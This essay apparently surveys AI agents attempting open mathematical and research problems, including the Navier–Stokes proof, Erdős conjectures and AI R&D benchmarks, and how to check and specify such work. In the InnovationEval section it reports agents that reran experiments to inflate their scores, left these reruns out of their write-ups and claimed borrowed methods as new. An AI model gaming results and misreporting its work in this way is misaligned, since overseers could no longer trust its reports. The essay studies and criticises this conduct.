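Agents that choose for themselves may drift towards familiar ideas, but people can assign them famous open problems. When OpenAI did this in 2026, its agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Agents have done much worse on open-ended research, where no computer can confirm the answer.

### Famous problems that agents solved

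Mathematicians had known since 1934 that the Navier–Stokes equations have generalised solutions, but not whether those solutions always stay smooth. OpenAI's agents proved that they don't by showing that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speeds in finite time.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, so they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few other important questions. Six Millennium Prize problems were still open, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups of agents tried to prove that fluids stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite.

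OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of them, a similar question about fluids without viscosity (the Euler equations). OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was its best chance, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later passed the most useful findings between them. The proof took 88 hours, and translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17.

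The Euler problem served as a pilot study. It took about 5,000 agent-hours, while the winning group of about 10,000 agents could have used up to 880,000 agent-hours. The whole effort produced about 300 billion output tokens, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. The internal model's actual cost isn't public, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the solution cost "millions of dollars".

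The rumour makes this a poor example of a blind long shot. It concerned unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had solved a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Even if none of the method leaked, hearing that experts have solved a problem is strong evidence that it can be solved now. An operator who picks a famous problem from a list usually doesn't know whether it can be solved now.

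Another of OpenAI's successes relied on tools that people had already built. In May, an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, which came from a question Erdős asked about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) explains that the last part of the argument required enough familiarity with class field theory, a branch of number theory, to see that existing results were sufficient. Connecting separate fields helped settle a famous problem in this case, although agents' tendency to make such connections looked like a weakness in the tests of idea generation.

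OpenAI's system succeeded here by refuting the conjecture. An operator should therefore assign some agents to try to refute a conjecture even when most experts believe it.

### How often the attempts fail

Nobody can tell from announced successes how likely the next attempt is to succeed. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviews papers that made substantial use of AI and lists 717 open problems. It counts 103 as still open and 93 as partly solved, so at most 521 (73%) have been fully solved. But researchers seldom write a paper about a problem on which their agent made no progress, and 36 of the problems were first posed in 2026, so nobody had had long to try them.

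The best figures come from *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős problems, chose 68 of the open conjectures. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and required that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models had one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to produce a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation.

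GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. Astra's solutions cost roughly $10,000 each. Its success rate was 3%, but with only two successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. The zeros are also hard to interpret, because a model with a 1% chance of solving each problem would still solve none about half the time.

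Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different setup. The table covers the 61 conjectures on which Astra completed more than one attempt. Astra solved none of the other seven.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
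| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

Conjecture 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and is probably the oldest of the problems that were still open. It concerns how tightly numbers can be packed below a given maximum if every subset must have a different sum. Astra first disproved it during the main test, but the solution didn't count because it cost $405, which was over the cost limit.

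The worked example at the start treated long shots as independent draws with the same odds, but repeated attempts at one problem don't work that way. Astra solved two conjectures every time and failed on most of the others every time, so the 3% mainly describes how many of the problems were within its reach. Repetition helped with the three conjectures it solved only some of the time, but all the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved. An operator with a fixed budget should probably try many problems once before trying any of them five times.

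These results may understate Astra's mathematical ability. An agent could find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results that Lean's library lacks. The agents also had no internet access, only a collection of papers dated up to 2022.

An earlier attempt on a less selective list of problems had a similar success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in a public Lean collection, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. The much higher rate in First Proof, seven out of ten, is probably due partly to the choice of problems, since the contributors already had short proofs of them all. First Proof also accepted proofs in ordinary language.

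Other figures can't be used as hit rates. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) examines a sweep in which an AI system screened 700 Erdős conjectures labelled as open and experts then evaluated the results. The 13 successes include answers that the system found in existing literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. A community wiki of AI work on Erdős problems doesn't record how many problems people attempted.

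Reported costs can mislead in the same way. *h1* (2026), which tests another proof-writing agent, reports costs only for problems the agent solved. On Erdős problem 125, all 16 runs ended because the Lean software timed out, so the problem has no reported cost even though the runs used computing time. An operator planning a budget needs the total spending, including spending on failures, divided by the number of solutions.

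### A record search without a new idea

Elliptic curves are equations of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. A curve's rank is the number of independent families of solutions in which *x* and *y* are fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and mathematicians have spent decades looking for curves of higher rank. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006. That record stood until 2024, when Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29.

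Anthropic's Claude then broke the record within days, as Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. By November, people using AI had found thousands of curves of rank at least 30. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column, the amateur number theorist Samuel Li estimates that the search had covered about 10 billion billion curves. Only three had a rank of at least 32.

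All the new records use a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular geometric surface to produce promising curves. Li has since found several other surfaces that work about as well, so the tools have improved a little. But finding more curves one at a time can't settle the deeper question of whether ranks have any upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three record curves, thinks that will take a "genuine new idea", and Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has one.

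Searching for curves of record rank suits agents because the method already exists and each candidate gets a clear score. Mathematicians would learn far more from a proof about the upper limit on rank, but an agent told to maximise rank has no reason to look for one. An operator who wants such a proof has to ask for it separately and expect a much lower chance of success.

### Research questions that no computer can check

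In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a useful way to train language models. The benchmark for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours to beat a strong existing method, with no internet access.

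Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Adjusted for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models claimed more than this. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Their logs show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both also presented methods based on earlier work as largely new.

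Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently learned about SDPO during training but still didn't match its results. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it in the write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, but that model fell short too. The agents therefore had trouble implementing a good idea as well as thinking of one.

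The comparison with people is harsher on agents than it looks, because SDPO is one of the human ideas that worked. Many human teams with the same 3,000 GPU-hours would also have failed to match it. Nobody knows how many, because Epoch AI didn't give the task to people. Even so, other tests suggest that agents have trouble producing new methods. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several models compete to improve a training score and found that none produced a fundamentally new method. The best solutions all used ingredients similar to those in the literature.

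In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions with no target score. These were the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's results as conference reviewers would. They gave scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

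The two agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Their first hypotheses also resembled those of the original authors. But each agent started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it within ten hours because the result was poor. Neither fundamentally changed course again. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

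The agents' own AI reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later identified. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. They also gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing tool that had rated their early drafts favorably.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test, these agents showed no sign of hiding experiments or inflating results. They gave up attractive claims and reported negative results, but their experiments were too weak to support the negative results either.

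### Why long shots need stricter checks

In both tests, agents drew conclusions that their experiments couldn't support. Such mistakes do more damage when few of the ideas are true. Suppose 1% of an agent's ideas are true, and a check passes 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Out of 10,000 ideas, 90 true ones and 495 false ones would pass, so only about 15% of the apparent successes would be real. If half of the ideas were true, the same check would pass 4,500 true ones and 250 false ones, and about 95% of the apparent successes would be real.

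In general, if *b* is the share of ideas that are true, *s* the chance that a true idea passes and *f* the chance that a false one does, the share of apparent successes that are real is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Reruns like those Sol and Fable 5 used make *f* much larger. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking good in one run, it has a 51% chance of looking good at least once in 14 independent runs. The table shows how this affects the results and how a much stricter check would change them.

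| Check | 1% of ideas true | 10% true | 50% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 5% of false ideas | 15% real | 67% real | 95% real |
| The same check, best of 14 runs | 2% real | 18% real | 66% real |
| Passes 0.05% of false ideas | 95% real | 99% real | over 99% real |

A check that is good enough for incremental work can therefore leave a portfolio of long shots almost useless. For the long shots in this example to be as trustworthy as the incremental work, their check would have to pass about a hundredth as many false ideas.

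Lean provides such a check. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, a separate program confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly the right statement, adds no assumptions and is valid at every step. Even attempts at the least likely conjecture therefore produce almost no false successes, so operators can reasonably try problems with a 3% chance of success.

Most of the remaining risk is in the statement being proved, which may not capture the question people care about. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements resolved in the earlier sweep came from seven Erdős problems, only four of which were clearly settled, even though the proofs were correct. In one of the other three, the answer depended on the meaning of "density", and in another the agent had resolved only a variant of the question.

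Experimental research has no equivalent of Lean, but an operator can save the strict checks for ideas that have already passed an easier one. In the example, 585 ideas pass the first check. Repeating the check on those with fresh data leaves 81 true ideas and about 25 false ones. A third round leaves 73 true ideas and about one false one, so 98% of the remaining ideas are true. The two extra rounds add only about 7% to the number of checks. However, they lose 17 more true ideas, and they help only if the errors are independent, because a false idea that passes due to a flawed dataset would pass every time that dataset is used.

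A weak experiment can also lead an agent to reject good ideas. If the experiment detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that abandons an idea after one failure will reject 70% of the ideas that work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested risked this most with their boldest ideas, because they tried those first and with small experiments. An operator could require a larger experiment before an agent drops an ambitious idea, and independent replication before it reports one as a success. Agents that finish with half their budget unspent could use the remainder for both.

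## How well agents judge which research is worth doing

Operators can't run a large experiment for every ambitious idea, so someone has to choose which ideas to test before seeing any results. In recent tests of this judgment, agents did well when a person had set the goal and they got a score quickly. They did worse at choosing between proposals, and worse still at identifying which questions are worth asking.

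### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most thorough test of experiment choice. Its authors wrote eight AI research tasks with no solutions online, each scored on a continuous scale. To separate judgment from coding skill, they let the model under test only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it on a single GPU. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent under the same limits, and compared models with the best human attempt at each task.

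One study measures research taste as compute efficiency. If an expert needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide mainly because results on single tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed its result. The comparison disadvantaged the model in one way, because it set the average of several runs against the best human attempt. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, and a human attempt cost $9,123.

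This is good evidence that an agent can choose experiments well, but Opus 5.5 only had to improve a score that other people had chosen. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, contrast the "much cleaner field of AI R&D" with their own subject, political science. Jaffe and Sherburn write that they "do not measure significant aspects of taste, such as picking problems worth solving", and they attribute most of the progress on their tasks to "shallow and moderate optimization".

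Their own results support this. They had a model sort 540 of the agents' submissions by originality. Most were tuned versions or combinations of published methods, a few changed a published component, and none contained a component new to the literature. About 1,600 more experiments from the best runs contained none either. But the experts didn't invent any components either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned versions, 72% were combinations and 8% changed a component. The tasks may not have called for invention, at least within 40 GPU-hours.

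Models' speed has also improved much more quickly than the quality of their results. Since December 2025, the best compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of the final result, relative to the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Reaching a good result sooner saves a lot of computing on incremental problems, but on a long shot it matters more whether the agent can reach one at all.

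Researchers on ambitious problems often have to invent their own measure of progress, so Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the agents on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts might also have slowed down without the scoring method. The experts were also better at telling real gains from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

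Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares models with the company's researchers in ordinary work. In sessions from early 2026 where researchers investigated open-ended problems with Claude, Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed several models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It favored Claude Opus 4.5 over the researcher 51% of the time, and the later Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

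Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement. In a footnote, it reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, where the models won about 20% of the time. If a model won 64% of the time at detours and 20% elsewhere, it would beat the researcher overall only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours. The models therefore seem more useful for giving researchers a second opinion than for replacing them.

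Anthropic also describes agents that did far better than two of its researchers on the safety problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while the agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

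### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, four to a question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark is the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Scores from researchers outside that researcher's discussion favored the same proposal 77% of the time.

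Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and Baig and colleagues couldn't distinguish any other model's results from guessing. With 92 pairs, each model's figure could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the ranking of the models is not very reliable.

Some of the errors were systematic. Researchers and models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but models did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. An operator can deal with both problems by hiding the question and asking in both orders.

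The 77% is harder to interpret because the researchers often disagreed with one another. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement was clearly above chance only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and was still strongly confident, and even then it was 68%. The researchers also judged quickly, spending about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

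A narrower task is to spot proposals whose experiments couldn't answer the research question. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* from 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They removed the results, leaving only the hypothesis and the experimental plan, and labelled each plan sound or flawed using the conference reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve models then judged the plans, approving on average 92% of the sound ones and 74% of the flawed ones.

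With a stricter prompt to reject any plan that was not clearly strong, models approved fewer unsound plans (20%) but also fewer sound ones (36%). The last column of the table applies these rates to a pool in which one plan in ten is sound.

| Judge | Sound plans approved | Flawed plans approved | Share of approved plans that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model, ordinary prompt | 91.8% | 74.0% | 12% |
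| Average model, strict prompt | 36.2% | 19.9% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 74.6% | 35.4% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 66.4% | 27.8% | 21% |

An average model with the ordinary prompt raises the share of sound plans only from 10% to 12%. The best combinations of model and prompt roughly double the share. GPT-5.4 with the strict prompt rejected every plan, so operators need to test a prompt on plans already known to be good or bad before relying on it.

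The conference reviewers had seen the full papers, so a disappointing result may have lowered their opinion of the plan. But when 12 researchers judged 327 of the plans without seeing any results, models still approved 65% of those the researchers considered flawed. Newer models may do better. A long shot can be sound, since soundness depends on whether the experiment could answer the question, not on whether the answer will be yes. Checking soundness is therefore a fairer first test of bold ideas than asking whether they will succeed, but an operator who uses the average model with a strict prompt would reject nearly two thirds of the sound ones.

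### Choosing the question

Hall and Myers tested problem choice more directly, by comparing models with Jim Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former PhD adviser. In *SnyderBench*, 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. The models first read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. PhD candidates and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which question would teach more about American politics.

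GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost every model released since January 2026 has won more often than it has lost, largely because newer models look for natural experiments, in which an accident of history or law separates otherwise similar groups. GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its comparisons on design, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results. No OpenAI model won more than half its comparisons on the value of the research question, and only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder on that measure.

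The models' lead on design may be smaller than it looks. Snyder had to find real data and deal with its flaws, while a model could propose a neat natural experiment that would prove unworkable once someone looked for the records. The human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were more valuable, so their verdicts can't establish that Snyder's questions were better than the models'. Snyder's papers were also famous, and a fair comparison would include the questions that Snyder tried and dropped.

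Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question is partly a "relational good", something people value because a person made it. This can't easily explain the verdicts, because the graders didn't know who had written each proposal. A simpler possibility is that political scientists want different things from a question, so no single ranking would satisfy them all. An operator in such a field has to say what the research is for before asking an agent to choose a question.

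### Running every proposal, including those ranked last

None of these tests of proposals checked how the research turned out, but Kanke's *rTaste* did on a small scale. Six models each read seven papers on language processing, recent enough that hardly any follow-up work existed. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies. It set a passing threshold for each result, gave a probability of passing and ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, spending up to 45 minutes on one GPU for each.

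Most of the 415 experiments ran as planned, and model judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Few were adventurous. About 66% built on the paper they started from, 24% checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models made eight attempts, some alone and some in teams, and wrote down the same experiment first every time.

The agents' forecasts were more accurate than a baseline that gave every experiment the average pass rate from the other papers. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the experiment passes and 0.64 if it fails, so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, and the baseline would have scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the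 five proposals did about as well as the agent that had designed them, so the agent's literature searches and reading of the paper's code did not measurably improve its forecasts.

The agent's rankings were less useful. Its first choice was the experiment the judges valued most 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the agent had written first would have done about as well. The ranking was better by 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8 points worse to 15 points better, so a useful advantage remains possible.

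Agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and rank them near the top. Of the experiments written first, 61% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had drawn up from the paper alone, compared with 35% of those written fifth. Experiments ranked first passed their thresholds 47% of the time, compared with 29% for those ranked last.

Pass rates can undervalue long shots. Experiments that went beyond the paper in an unexpected way passed less often than the others, though they were sound, valuable and new at least as often. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of these less obvious experiments and also set stricter thresholds for their own work. Their sound experiments passed 25% of the time, compared with 52% for those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. An operator who ranked models by pass rate would choose the Claude models, even though they proposed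 fewer of the less obvious experiments.

A failure could also depend on the threshold the agent had set. In one case, four proposals tested the same idea and all four results supported it. Three had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave useful evidence about the hypothesis.

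Models supplied every label in the study, and the judges rated value after seeing the results. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, so a careless ranking had no consequences for them. The experiments had an average pass rate of 37%, so they weren't long shots. The Brier score is also a poor test of forecasts about long shots. If a project has a 2% chance of success, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0196 on average and a forecast of zero scores 0.0200. An agent that gave every long shot no chance would therefore look almost as accurate as one that knew the exact odds.

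Jaffe and Sherburn found similar partial skill when they asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their tasks. The best models' errors were about halfway between the errors from guessing that each score would equal the previous one and the minimum error that random variation allows. Most of these experiments, too, were ordinary steps on a known problem.

### How AI ideas fared after months of work

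Larger projects test an idea better, but they need people to carry them out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas in natural language processing, 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. The researchers received their ideas at random, weren't told who had written them, and spent an average of 103 hours on each. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas had come from then scored the finished papers and code from 1 to 10. The table compares these scores with the ones other reviewers had given the same ideas as written proposals.

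| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the other group on every measure before anyone tried them, but lower on all of them afterwards. With only 43 projects, the final difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell by more, and that difference is statistically significant. The model was old by 2026, so the scores of current agents' ideas may not fall by the same amount.

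The finding about reviewers is more likely to still hold. Si and colleagues found that scores given before the work mostly correlated only weakly with scores given afterwards. For the AI ideas, the excitement scores had a moderate negative correlation, so the ideas that reviewers found most exciting beforehand tended to get lower excitement scores afterwards. This is a reason to be careful with any rating of untested proposals, including those in *TASTE* and *SnyderBench*. But all the ideas in the study were meant to be feasible within three months, so it can't show whether reviewers are better or worse at recognising a promising long shot.

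### What agreement with people can show

Human disagreement limits how high even a perfect judge could score. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability *a*, making mistakes independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

This equals 77% when *a* is about 0.87. If the researchers in *TASTE* fit this description, a judge that always picked the better proposal would match their choices only 87% of the time. A model could score higher by learning the researchers' mistakes. At the original agreement rate of 53%, *a* would be about 0.62, so a perfect judge would score only about 62% on a benchmark built from those choices.

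The assumption that researchers make independent mistakes is optimistic. Suppose that the safer proposal is the better one in 60% of pairs, but every researcher always picks the safer one. They would always agree with each other but be right only 60% of the time. If models were scored on agreement with these researchers, one that always picked the safer proposal would get a perfect score, while one that recognised the good long shots would score lower. NIH reviewers penalise risky grants, which suggests that this kind of shared caution does occur.

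Choosing pairs that people agree on can make this worse. Baig and colleagues had to filter their data, because otherwise they would mostly have been measuring noise. But filtering removes the ideas that experts disagree about most, and those may include some of the best long shots. A test that keeps only the clear cases can't show whether a model judges the divisive ones well.

Checking for agreement can still catch blunders. If a model's choice between two proposals changes when their order is swapped, it isn't judging them properly, whichever proposal is better. An operator can also learn from a model's disagreements with experts by funding a few of the disputed projects and seeing whether the model or the experts were right.

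### How long outcomes take

Checking an agent's estimates against outcomes avoids these problems, but it takes a very long time with long shots. The operator needs to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose an agent gives each of its projects a 2% chance of success, and all of them fail. By the usual standard, the operator can reject the 2% figure once so many failures in a row would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the figure were right. If the projects are independent, that takes 149 failures, because the chance of 148 in a row is still 5.03% (0.98¹⁴⁸).

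| Stated chance of success | Failures in a row needed to reject it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If an agent says that each project has a 2% chance of success, it would have to fail 149 times in a row before that estimate could be rejected at the 5% level. In general, the number of failures needed is roughly 3 divided by the stated chance. At the $300 limit that Adamczewski and Bloom set for each attempt at an Erdős problem, 149 failures could cost almost $45,000. At 103 hours a project, as in the study by Si and colleagues, they would take more than 15,000 hours of work. Even then, the test would reliably detect only large overestimates. If the true chance were 1%, the agent would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 149 attempts, which would be enough to keep its 2% estimate from being rejected.

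The same arithmetic suggests ways to learn faster, though none of the studies has tested them. An agent could forecast intermediate results as well as the final one. It might break a 2% chance into a 50% chance that a pilot works, a 40% chance that the result then holds up at a larger scale, and a 10% chance that this leads to the full solution. If the agent gave each of its first 20 pilots a 50% chance and only five worked, the operator would have good reason to doubt its forecasts, since five or fewer would work only about 2% of the time if they were right. Such forecasts take little extra effort. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping without being asked.

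Intermediate forecasts help only if the agent is wrong about the early steps. If it is wrong about the last step, the operator needs 29 failures at that stage, and only one project in five gets that far, so the test still takes about 145 projects. The agent may also choose easy milestones. The thresholds in *rTaste* show how much depends on the choice of threshold, so someone other than the agent should choose it.

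Operators can also test an agent's ranking of problems long before they can test its probabilities. GPT-6 Astra eventually solved five of the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Suppose that, before the attempts began, another agent had ranked all 68 by their chance of being solved, and all five were in the top half of its list. A random ranking would put all five there only 2.7% of the time. A good ranking may be enough for choosing projects even if every probability is too high, but the operator would still need accurate probabilities to decide how much of the budget to give long shots.

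A ranking test needs results for the low-ranked projects too. An operator who runs only an agent's favourites never finds out what the rejected ideas would have produced, and so can't tell whether the agent chose well or most of its ideas were good. Kanke could run everything because the experiments were small. With expensive projects, the operator could run a random sample of the rejected ones, perhaps one in twenty. Kanke also proposes giving an agent a fixed budget to divide among its own ideas. The agent could revise the division after seeing the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget, so that their choices could be compared with the agent's.

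## Specifying and training the willingness to take research risks

An agent can divide its budget sensibly only if it knows what the operator wants. Telling it to be ambitious leaves most of that unspecified. A written specification can fill in the details, but the agent also has habits from training, which depend on how its developer scored its attempts.

### What a specification must state

The specification should first state whether only the best result counts or whether results add up, because that determines what the agent should do after a modest success. If only the best result counts, as in a search for the fastest version of one program, the agent should turn to long shots. If results add up, as with improvements to hundreds of small tools, it should keep ranking projects by expected value per unit of budget.

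The operator should next set the share of the budget reserved for long shots, measured in computing time or money, because an agent could meet a quota of projects with a few ten-minute trials. The workflow should enforce this share, since Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept to small changes after a bold one failed, even though its instructions allowed another bold one. The share can also change as the budget runs down, as the balance in PrimeScientist does.

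Before each project starts, the agent should record its estimates of the project's chance of success and payoff, and the workflow should prevent later edits. These estimates determine which projects qualify for the reserve. The operator can quickly detect an agent that passes off easy projects as long shots, because if ten projects each had a 5% chance, three or more would succeed only about 1% of the time. Overconfidence takes longer to detect, because the operator needs 59 failures in a row to reject a stated chance of 5% at the 5% significance level. The payoff estimate needs a second opinion, because an agent can make any project look worthwhile by inflating it, and the operator never learns the true payoff of a project that fails.

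A stopping rule needs a minimum amount of work as well as a limit. Without a minimum, agents may drop their boldest ideas after one weak experiment, as Kirgis and colleagues saw in the agents they tested. The specification should also define who may change it. Otherwise, an agent that is short of results could improve its record by shrinking the reserve or loosening a threshold.

The table shows what such a specification might look like for a group with 1,000 GPU-hours. The numbers are only an illustration.

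| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts | The best result on each problem, added up across problems |
| Reserve | 200 GPU-hours for projects with a stated chance of success of 5% or less and a higher expected payoff than routine work |
| Record | Chance of success, payoff, cost and the result that would end the project, all fixed before the start |
| Minimum effort | 20 GPU-hours and one repeat of the main experiment before the agent drops a long shot |
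| Limit | 100 GPU-hours, or 40 if the pilot misses a threshold that someone else set |
| Changes | The agent may propose them, the research lead decides, and the log keeps every version |

Tolerance of failed research should not extend to unsafe or dishonest conduct. An agent that spends the reserve on a sound idea that doesn't work has done what the operator asked. But an agent that reruns a useless method until one run looks good, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did in Epoch AI's test, has misled the operator. An agent that uses a computer without permission may harm other people. Neither kind of misconduct is a research risk in the sense used here. The specification should apply its rules of conduct to every attempt, including failed ones, and give no credit for a successful attempt that broke them.

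### How the reward sets the appetite for risk

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a grader scores each one, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The way training combines the scores determines how much risk the model learns to take.

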